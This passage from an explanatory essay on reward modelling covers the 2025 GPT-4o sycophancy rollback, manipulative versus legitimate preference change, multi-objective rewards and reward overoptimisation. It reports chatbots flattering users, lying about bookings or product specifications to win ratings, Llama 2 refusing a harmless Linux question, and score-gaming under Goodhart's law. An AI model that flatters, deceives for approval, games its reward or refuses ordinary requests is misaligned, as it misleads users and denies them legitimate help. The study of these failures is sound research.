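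In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

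Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The episode shows that the problem isn't confined to simulations, although the evidence for the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report how the model would have behaved with only the new rating signal or with every change except that signal. The update was also available too briefly to show that it changed anyone's preferences. The episode does show that a company can train a chatbot on what users approve of in the moment and get one it doesn't want to keep.

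In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where flattery wears off or leads to decisions that users regret. It wouldn't help if users came to like flattery more, because they would then approve of the change in their later ratings. In Bob's example, using his final opinion instead of his first reaction makes the influence look better.

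### When is a changed preference legitimate?

People often want to change. A student may start out wanting a chatbot to give the answers and later prefer hints, having learned that hints work better. Someone may use a therapy chatbot because they want to stop wanting something. A system that always defended their initial preferences would be useless to both of them. So, to address the worries about Bob, a developer should try to prevent manipulation, not preference change in general.

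Franklin and colleagues separate permissible preference change from manipulation by asking how the change came about and what the person thinks of it. They draw several criteria from earlier work in philosophy and behavioural science:

- The person should be able to understand why they have the new preference, which rules out subliminal influence.
- The influence should engage their capacity for reflective choice.
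- It should serve their interests instead of those of whoever designed the system.
- It should help them pursue their own goals without replacing those goals.

The student's case passes easily if the chatbot explains why it gives hints. Lying about a booking to get a better rating fails. Education in a broader sense is harder to judge, because a good course in philosophy or medicine may change a student's goals as well as how they pursue them. The last criterion would count against such a course, even if the student understood the process and welcomed the result.

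Franklin and colleagues also emphasise meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Diana may want to be someone who enjoys exercise even while she'd rather stay on the couch. If she agreed to the nudges beforehand, that is a reason to treat her differently from Bob, which the model's numbers don't reflect. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because each reward function evaluates actions and situations but not the change from one reward function to another.

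Meta-preferences don't always settle the matter. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her earlier request may have been a considered plan to resist temptation, or she may have since reconsidered it. Franklin and colleagues say a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also warn against assuming that calm reflection always reveals what someone really wants, since some people feel their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments.

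A reward model can apply some of these criteria from the text, such as by giving a lower score to a reply that hides a risk or falsely claims a booking succeeded. But the text of one answer usually doesn't show whether the user asked for help changing, whether they would have objected a month earlier, or whether they understand how the chatbot has influenced them.

A developer could at least measure the influence by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot, one more agreeable than the other, and having both groups compare the same pairs of answers after a month. If the group with the more agreeable chatbot preferred flattery more often, the chatbot probably caused the difference. The developer would still have to ask what users wanted beforehand and what they understood about the process to find out whether the change was legitimate. It would be best to ask users what they want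 before the month begins, because those who have already changed might misremember their old preferences.

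## Does using several rewards solve the problem?

A developer could score each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and decide later how much each score should count. This helps only if several rewards can express something that a single reward can't. Reinforcement learning researchers have argued for years about whether they can, mostly without language models in mind.

### Can one reward express every goal?

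In 2004, Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes the bolder hypothesis that an agent maximising a reward in a rich enough environment would develop abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. The paper treats the two hypotheses as separate, but says that a scalar reward can represent many kinds of goal, including "weighted combinations of objectives".

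Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums can't reach every good compromise between objectives, and that no scalar can represent some strict orders of priority. They also pointed out that an agent that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again when priorities change, while one that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once.

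Silver and colleagues regard problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising a reward, while Vamplew and colleagues regard a single reward as the special case with one objective. In a later essay, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a scalar reward can express a goal. It describes a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything that has happened so far. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it causes. That reward may depend on the whole history.

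Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom, that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if the utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

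where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is the rest of the history, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1.

A reward model reads the whole prompt and answer before it returns a score, so within one answer it doesn't need the fifth axiom. It does need the other four, and some ways of combining objectives violate them. Bowling and colleagues show this for a rule that maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. Here is a made-up case with the same structure, in which the developer wants the most helpful chatbot whose average safety is at least zero:

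| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average safety | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 5 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A half the time, C half the time | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B half the time, C half the time | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |

The developer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But the developer prefers an equal mixture of B and C to an equal mixture of A and C. This violates the independence axiom, so no single reward can rank the policies as the developer does, even though the developer's rule seems sensible.

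### A compromise that no weights select

The standard example of what weighted sums miss has three policies and two objectives:

| Policy | First objective | Second objective | Equal-weight average | Worse objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the first | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Specialist in the second | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the first objective has a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1-w$, the specialists score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, and the compromise always scores 4. At least one specialist always scores 5 or more, so no fixed weights select the compromise. A rule that maximises the worse of the two objectives does select it. If the compromise were worth 6 on both objectives, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it too. Weighted sums fail to select only compromises that fall below the straight line between the specialists on a graph of the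 two objectives.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not yet against a single score. Suppose each policy always gives one kind of answer. The developer can score each answer by the lower of its two values, which gives 0, 0 and 4. Because both values are functions of the text, so is this score, and the developer can use it to train the language model in the usual way.

A scalar reward falls short when the rule applies to averages over many answers. Tossing a coin to choose between the two specialists gives an average of 5 on both objectives, so the coin toss has a higher worse average than any of the three policies in the table. No score for individual answers can reproduce that ranking, because the average score of a mixture always lies between the scores of the answers it mixes and so can't be higher than both.

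Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for rules that rank policies by their average returns on several objectives. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as such a rule, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Maximising the lowest average return therefore has no equivalent scalar reward, unless the same objective has the lowest return, or ties for it, under every policy.

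A strict priority for one objective usually can't be expressed as a single reward either. Suppose safe answers get 1 for safety, unsafe ones get 0, and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10. Multiplying safety by 11 and adding helpfulness ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. But a policy that is unsafe one percentage point more often loses only 0.11 on average, so it still scores higher overall if its average helpfulness rises by more than 0.11.

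Whether this matters for a chatbot depends on what the objectives measure. If the first specialist helps fully with dangerous requests and the second refuses them all, tossing a coin between them is a bad compromise, because refusing one request doesn't undo the harm done by helping with another. In that case, the rule should apply to each answer, and a scalar can represent it. If the objectives measure the satisfaction of two groups of users, their average satisfaction may matter instead.

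Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note that applying a non-linear rule to each attempt slows learning, because the reward arrives only at the end. RLHF for chatbots already has this drawback, since the reward model scores each answer as a whole. The objection is more serious for an agent working through hundreds of steps.

### Goals that connect several answers

A chatbot is helping to write a report in two parts. The developer doesn't mind whether it uses British or American spelling, as long as both parts match. A reward model that scores each part without seeing the other can't score whether their spelling matches.

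British spelling scores $b_1$ in the first part and $b_2$ in the second, and American spelling scores $a_1$ and $a_2$. The consistent reports total $b_1 + b_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$, and the inconsistent ones total $b_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 + b_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the consistent reports can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones.

This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of events. For each, they prove that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express. In another of their examples, the task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A reward that depends only on the current position and move can't express this task.

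They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting they tested, some of the random tasks had no reward that could express them. The test environments typically had four states and three actions, so we can learn little about language from these tests.

If the developer has one particular policy in mind, a scalar reward for it always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by giving +1 for doing what that policy would do and −1 for anything else. For example, the developer could reward British spelling and penalize any other. But in general this method requires knowing the best action in every situation, which leaves little to learn. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank flawed policies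 correctly.

Two rewards can solve the spelling problem. The first gives +1 for British spelling in part one and −1 for it in part two, and the second does the reverse. Consistent reports total zero on both rewards, while inconsistent ones are negative on one of them, so the developer can require that neither total is negative. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies in a similar way. Adding the two rewards together would make consistent and inconsistent reports indistinguishable, because every report would then total zero.

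The number of rewards matters less here than the information they're given. Giving the reward model both parts would be simpler, since one score for the whole report can express the preference. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a reward with some memory of earlier steps can rank the policies as required but a Markov reward can't.

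### Separate scores with weights

In practice, developers who use several rewards nearly always turn them back into one number. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three stages at which a developer can keep objectives apart: when producing the candidate answers, when judging them and when training on the judgements. The usual design does it at the second stage. One network reads the prompt and answer and returns several scores, $r_1$ to $r_d$, and training uses

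$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and uses a small gating network to weight them based on the prompt (*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, 2026). Correctness could then count for more in a medical question than in a request for a limerick.

The final score is still a scalar function of the prompt and answer, so an ordinary reward model could in principle return the same scores. The benefit comes from the training data, because people have to rate each objective separately, which makes it clear which standard each label refers to. When one score covers all the objectives, as in the HH-RLHF experiments, the balance between them depends on how many labels of each kind there are. Collecting more helpfulness labels for a separate helpfulness score makes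 that score more accurate without giving it more weight.

Setting the weights is hard because the scores may be on different scales. Suppose raters agree 90% of the time about which of two answers is more helpful, and 75% of the time about which is less harmful. A Bradley–Terry fit gives score gaps of 2.20 and 1.10. With equal weights, helpfulness counts twice as much in this comparison, perhaps partly because harm is harder to judge.

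One remedy is to rescale each reward before adding them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a method called GDPO that normalises each reward's advantage separately. An advantage is how far an answer scores above or below the others in its group. But normalising can inflate trivial differences. Suppose a group has only two answers. A scores 1.00 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, while B scores 0.99 and 0.90. B is far ahead if the raw scores are added, but normalising makes the two differences the same size, so A and B tie.

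Developers can also choose a weight by testing how often it changes which answer ranks higher. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the accuracy of their final answer plus 0.25 times a search score, which rewards finding useful material along the way. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one, but the search score can reverse the order when the accuracies are closer. An answer with an accuracy of 0.6 and a search score of 0.2 totals 0.65, while one with 0.5 and 0.9 totals 0.725. Before the main training, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often such reversals happened. This check takes little compute and would work for any pair of rewards.

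Some methods don't use a fixed weighted sum. The paper that describes GDPO lists methods that adjust the weights during training, methods that raise the weight on a constraint until the model satisfies it, and Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is 10 on both objectives, each specialist in the earlier example has a largest shortfall of 10 and the compromise has one of 6, so Tchebycheff scalarisation selects the compromise. All these methods still give the training algorithm one number at a time.

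A single-score reward model may already contain something like a weighted sum of objectives. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) searches for objectives, described in ordinary language, that reproduce existing reward signals. Its method was the only one tested that consistently scored above 90% on the paper's measure of fit. This helps explain what such a reward model favours, but a good fit doesn't mean the raters had those objectives in mind.

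### Grading against a list of criteria

Rubric-based grading replaces the fixed set of scores with written criteria, which a language model usually applies. One criterion might be that an answer mentions the main side effects of a drug. The rubric is part of the grader's input, so the grader no longer has to infer what "better" means.

*STAGE* (2026) includes two baselines that use the same 15 criteria. In one, the grader considers all 15 and returns a single score from 1 to 5. In the other, it scores each criterion separately, and training uses the average. The single score hides how the grader trades one criterion against another. Averaging makes the trade-offs explicit, but giving every criterion a weight of 1/15 is a strong assumption. If each criterion is scored from 1 to 5, an answer that drops from 5 to 1 on safety loses 4/15 of a point, which it can recover by gaining one point on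 each of four minor criteria.

A developer could avoid this by setting the total to zero whenever an answer fails a critical criterion. That rule is non-linear, but it applies to one answer at a time, so a scalar function can represent it.

Raters can also explain their choices in writing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two answers before picking one. A model that guesses will pick the right answer half the time. The researchers compared the models' critiques with human ones and found that, even for leading models of the time, many correct choices came with a flawed critique: 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

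They therefore changed the reward used to train the reward model. A wrong choice gets 0, a correct choice gets 1, and a correct choice whose critique matches the human one gets $1+\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. After about 70 steps, two models trained this way consistently did better on a validation set than with ordinary training. The human critique carries more information than the choice alone because it can show whether a rater disliked an error or the tone.

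The measure of whether a critique is flawed is rough, because a critique can identify a real problem that the human rater didn't mention. Written reasons also don't perfectly record a rater's judgement. In Wu's experiment, for example, some people defended choices that had been swapped.

### Different weights for different users

If people want different things, the developer can make the weights an input. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) uses a separate reward model for each objective and combines their scores into one number with a list of preference weights. Suppose a long answer scores 9 for completeness and 2 for brevity, and a short one scores 5 and 8. A user who puts more than 60% of the weight on completeness should get the long answer, and everyone else should get the short one.

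Training a separate language model for every set of weights would be expensive, so *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a small portfolio of models to cover the range of preferences. When a user's priorities change, the developer can switch that user to another model without collecting new labels. This gives developers some of the flexibility that Vamplew and colleagues wanted.

The condition can also be a fact about the user. In the Pell Grant example, the best single answer is worth 2 on average. If the reward model and the chatbot both have information about who needs the grant, each student can get the right answer, which is worth 10 to the 20% who need the grant and 1 to the rest. The average then rises to 2.8.

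In theory, conditioning helps even if the chatbot doesn't know who is asking. Suppose students choose with random error, according to the Bradley–Terry model. A single reward fitted to all their comparisons still scores the grant answer lower. Separate rewards for each group score it 10 higher for the students who need it and 1 lower for the others. Averaged over all students, its score is 1.2 higher, which gives the correct ranking by average value.

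This would be hard with real data, though. With a gap of 10, a student who needs the grant picks the other answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a dataset of realistic size couldn't distinguish that gap from one of 8 or 15. The calculation also assumes that random errors are equally large in both groups.

Conditioning on written instructions is more straightforward. InstructGPT's two sets of instructions could produce opposite rankings of the same answers. An ordinary reward model can't fit both rankings, but one that takes the instructions as input along with the answers can.

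The developer still has to decide which conditions the reward should depend on. A user who likes flattery would get more of it from a reward model that faithfully represents their tastes. There are also some facts about a person that a chatbot shouldn't use or know.

### Letting raters say that two answers can't be compared

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward rules out incomparability. Either two numbers are equal or one is larger, so a rater who finds two options too different to rank has no way to express that.

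Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat such pairs as evidence, whereas the researchers behind the 2017 video-clip experiments discarded them. Their raters can choose the first option, choose the second, call the two equally good or call them incomparable. The model gives each option a list of $d$ utilities, one for each objective. If $\delta$ is the list of differences between the two options and $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, the four labels have these scores:

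- First is better: $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$
- Second is better: $-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$
- Equally good: $\alpha$
- Incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$

The probability of each label is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the rater uses the last two labels, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive the rater is to conflict between objectives. With one objective and only the first two labels, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

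The table applies the model to the policies from the earlier example and to one with zero value on both objectives, using $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| First option | Second option | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 93.6% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| (4, 4) | (10, 0) | 0.9% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 85.5% |
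| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that scores each option by its total would predict an even split in both the first and last rows. The new model can distinguish a pair of identical options from a pair with opposite trade-offs.

Using several rewards can make the model harder to fit. The loss for the Bradley–Terry model is convex in the difference between two scores, which makes the fit easier to find. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has this property. This is because differences of (10, −10) and (−10, 10) should both make "incomparable" the most likely label, while their midpoint, (0, 0), should make "equally good" the most likely. Training may therefore settle on a poor fit, and their bound on the resulting error includes a term that more data doesn't reduce. For two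 objectives, they give an efficient way to find the best fit if the number of features is fixed.

The comparisons also don't fully reveal the objectives. The label probabilities depend only on the total difference and the spread of the differences around their average. With two objectives, the labels don't determine which is which or how large the conflict between them is relative to $\gamma$. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. For example, differences of 2, −1 and −1 have the same total and spread as differences of 1.73, −1.73 and 0, so they predict the same labels. A developer therefore couldn't recover separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from these labels alone.

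Drago and colleagues go back to a weighted sum to train a policy. With equal weights, the learned rewards give the same best policies as the true ones, because the data determine the total. But a weighted sum still can't select the compromise worth (4, 4). The work is mainly theoretical, illustrated with a small grid world, so it isn't known how well the model would fit comparisons of chatbot answers.

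Raters may also mean different things by "incomparable". Drago and colleagues accept that people may use the label because a request is ambiguous or information is missing, but their model assumes a conflict between objectives. It therefore couldn't distinguish a rater who understands neither of two tax answers from one who can't choose between speed and safety.

### Do several rewards judge answers better?

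*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares many reward models on tests of picking the better answer. It reports averages with and without RewardBench, which has known data contamination problems, and the table shows some of the results without it. PPE is a pair of tests, one based on human preferences and one on verifiably correct answers. RMB is another general test. OPRM, the paper's own design, predicts a probability for each point on a rating scale, which is similar to distributional preference learning.

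| Model | Output | Parameters | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | One score | 27 billion | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Critique, then a rating | 27 billion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | Several objectives, weighted | 8 billion | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| OPRM, small | Probabilities of ratings | 7 billion | 61.1 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 64.6 |
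| OPRM, larger | Probabilities of ratings | 32 billion | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 |

The two DeepSeek models make the fairest comparison because they are the same size and come from the same developer. The one that writes a critique first scores 11 points higher on RMB and 7 points lower on correctness, so their averages are almost equal. ArmoRM does worse than the single-score DeepSeek model, which is larger, but better than Skywork's single-score model, which has 27 billion parameters and averages 57.8. These models differ in size and training data, so the results don't show whether having several objectives helps. OPRM's lead isn't evidence that it helps either, because OPRM rates quality on one scale.

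The tests are also badly suited to the question because they measure only whether a model picks the better answer overall, not whether it rates one answer as kinder and the other as more accurate. A better test would change the stated priorities and check whether the model's ranking changes with them.

### What extra rewards leave out

Each separate score is still a scalar function of the text, so, like a single reward model, it leaves out anything else that affects raters' decisions. If raters' idea of a helpful answer shifts over time, a helpfulness score fitted to all the labels still averages the early and late views, and adding a separate harmlessness score doesn't change that.

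Separate scores can make one kind of drift easier to correct. When the rater who started out liking detail came to prefer brevity, the answers themselves didn't change, so scores for length and detail would still be right and only the weights would be out of date. The developer could estimate new weights from a fairly small number of recent comparisons instead of relabelling everything. But someone would first have to notice the change, which fixed weights don't reveal.

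Fixed weights make the trade-off between objectives visible. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, the developer will accept a loss of up to 2.3 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness gained. People can object to that figure, which they can't do when the balance depends on how many labels of each kind the developer happened to buy. The objectives still conflict, though, and adding a reward can upset the balance, as OpenAI believes happened when it added users' ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o.

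Adding more rewards doesn't help with consequences that raters can't see. In the simulated shop, the chatbot that claimed a television had 8K resolution would probably have done well on a separate honesty score too, because a customer who can't see the specifications can't tell that the claim is false. A program that looked up the specifications would catch the lie, whether its result was used as a separate score or as part of a single one.

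## How well do single-score reward models work in practice?

Developers train reward models to improve language models, not to describe human values. The score only has to rank the current model's likely answers accurately enough for training to improve the model. It can do this without accounting for the rater's mood, the user's income or regrets that emerge a month later. This would explain how the method has produced many useful chatbots despite its many theoretical faults.

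### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict accurately how often people prefer one answer to another. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two answers the same way as the true reward. This is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Changing the gaps between scores doesn't affect which answer is kept, as long as the order stays the same.

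An order-consistent score doesn't have to come from the Bradley–Terry model either. Sun and colleagues suggest training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether that answer won its comparison. The classifier's log odds then serve as the score. If raters are right more often than wrong about every pair, the ranking that agrees with the most labels is the true one, given enough data. (Sun and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect models, but it requires the model to match more than 85% of labels, which is hard when raters often disagree.)

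Reinforcement learning does use the sizes of the gaps, so it needs a separate argument. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that helps here. Let $g$ be any measurable property of an answer. Full optimisation with the penalty constant β changes the average of $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]},$$

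where the covariance is over answers from the starting model. Now let $g$ be the true reward. If the scores rank the answers correctly, $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ rise together, so their covariance can't be negative. Full optimisation against a correctly ordered score therefore never lowers the average true reward, however distorted the gaps are. The gaps only affect how much it rises.

This addresses the complaint that the Bradley–Terry model misdescribes how people choose well, but it doesn't address the complaint about hidden context, because it assumes that every answer has one fixed true value. Sun and colleagues state this as their first assumption and treat the differences between raters as random bias around that value. In the Pell Grant example, however, the two groups of students disagree about the correct order of the answers.

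### A score that only has to work nearby

A reward model largely infers an answer's score from similar answers in its training data, so it is probably most reliable near that data. It may be best to think of the score as a local approximation, like a straight line that follows a curve for a short stretch.

Suppose the quality of an answer with $L$ words is $0.02L - 0.00005L^2$. Between 50 and 150 words, quality rises from 0.88 to 1.88, and a score that adds 0.01 per word fits well. If a language model writes 100-word answers, training it to raise this score will improve them at first. But quality peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400, while the score keeps rising.

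If this reading is right, a reward model should be judged on answers like those of the model it will train. For example, errors in scoring very long answers do no harm until the trained model starts writing them.

### How often do reward models agree with people?

Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that early reward models typically peaked at 60–75% accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Guessing would get 50%, but even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would fall short of 100%, because raters disagree with each other. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time. If every pair was equally contentious, about 84% of raters took the majority's side on each one, so such a model would match about 84% of individual choices. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match only 73%.

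The figure doesn't seem to have changed much since. The models compared in the previous section scored between 61% and 68% on the human-preference half of PPE. We can't infer a trend from these figures because the early comparisons were different, but predicting an individual's choice is evidently still hard.

Reward models do much better at recognising answers that are right by some agreed standard. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a test of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. Guessing would get 25%. Among the models they list, the highest average belongs to an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2:

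| Subject | What the reward model has to do | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spot invented or incorrect facts | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Check constraints such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | Tell when to help and when to refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | Reject answers that miss the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | Prefer any right answer to any wrong one, without strong favourites among the right ones | 81.2 |
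| Average | | 84.1 |

Its average was higher than that of leading general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). Malik and colleagues, who include Lambert, chose correctness as their standard partly because human preferences are subjective. Someone's income or mood has little effect on whether a solution is correct, so the result is good evidence that a single score works for judging correctness, but not that it works for preferences that depend on a person's circumstances.

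### Accuracy and usefulness

A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better chatbot. Lambert and Calandra call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers fit the reward model to predict people's choices, train the language model to raise the score, and then evaluate the result on other tests. Because each step has a different objective, success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. Lambert and Calandra give the example of Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process", which means to stop a computer program. The model had evidently learned in training that refusing was good, but not which requests it should refuse.

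How much a reward model's accuracy matters depends on how the developer uses its score. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-n sampling, in which each model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16 for each prompt. The models' results on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

The link was much weaker when they trained a language model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They had been built from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. This fits the idea of a local approximation, since a reward model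 can be accurate in general but unreliable on the answers of the model it is used to train.

Benchmarks of personal preference may be an even weaker guide to how well reward models perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three of these benchmarks by how closely their rankings of reward models match rankings based on performance in use. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, and the other two did worse.

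Another reason is that accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers that the language model is likely to write. Suppose its three most likely answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order. The reward model is perfectly accurate on them, but the scores are so close that they provide almost no training signal.

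Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

$$\text{variance}^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance, so the researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance then depends on how much of the scale separates the answers the model actually writes. If most of the scale separates gibberish from sense, good answers and better ones get similar scores.

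In the main experiment, an existing reward model supplied the true reward, and a language model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on several imperfect copies of it. Another version kept the true ranking but had smaller differences between scores. This perfectly accurate version improved the language model more slowly than copies that ranked only 59–66% of the model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect copies worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect copies levelled off sooner, and some copies made the true reward fall.

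Across the reward models in this experiment, the early gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, and −0.40 with accuracy alone. The negative correlation is weak evidence because the researchers deliberately included an accurate reward model with low variance. Accuracy still matters in the long run. In another experiment, the least accurate of four public reward models had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward.

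A correctly ordered score guarantees the direction of improvement but not its speed. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which is why Wu's corrupted labels could halve a reward model's margins while hardly changing its accuracy.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reward models rank some answers incorrectly, and training favours answers with high scores whether or not those scores are accurate. At first, true quality rises along with the score. If training continues, quality levels off and then falls, which is known as overoptimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

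Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. They expressed the distance moved from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The gold score followed these curves, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ between the two methods:

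$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constant $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ the damage from going further. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

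Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

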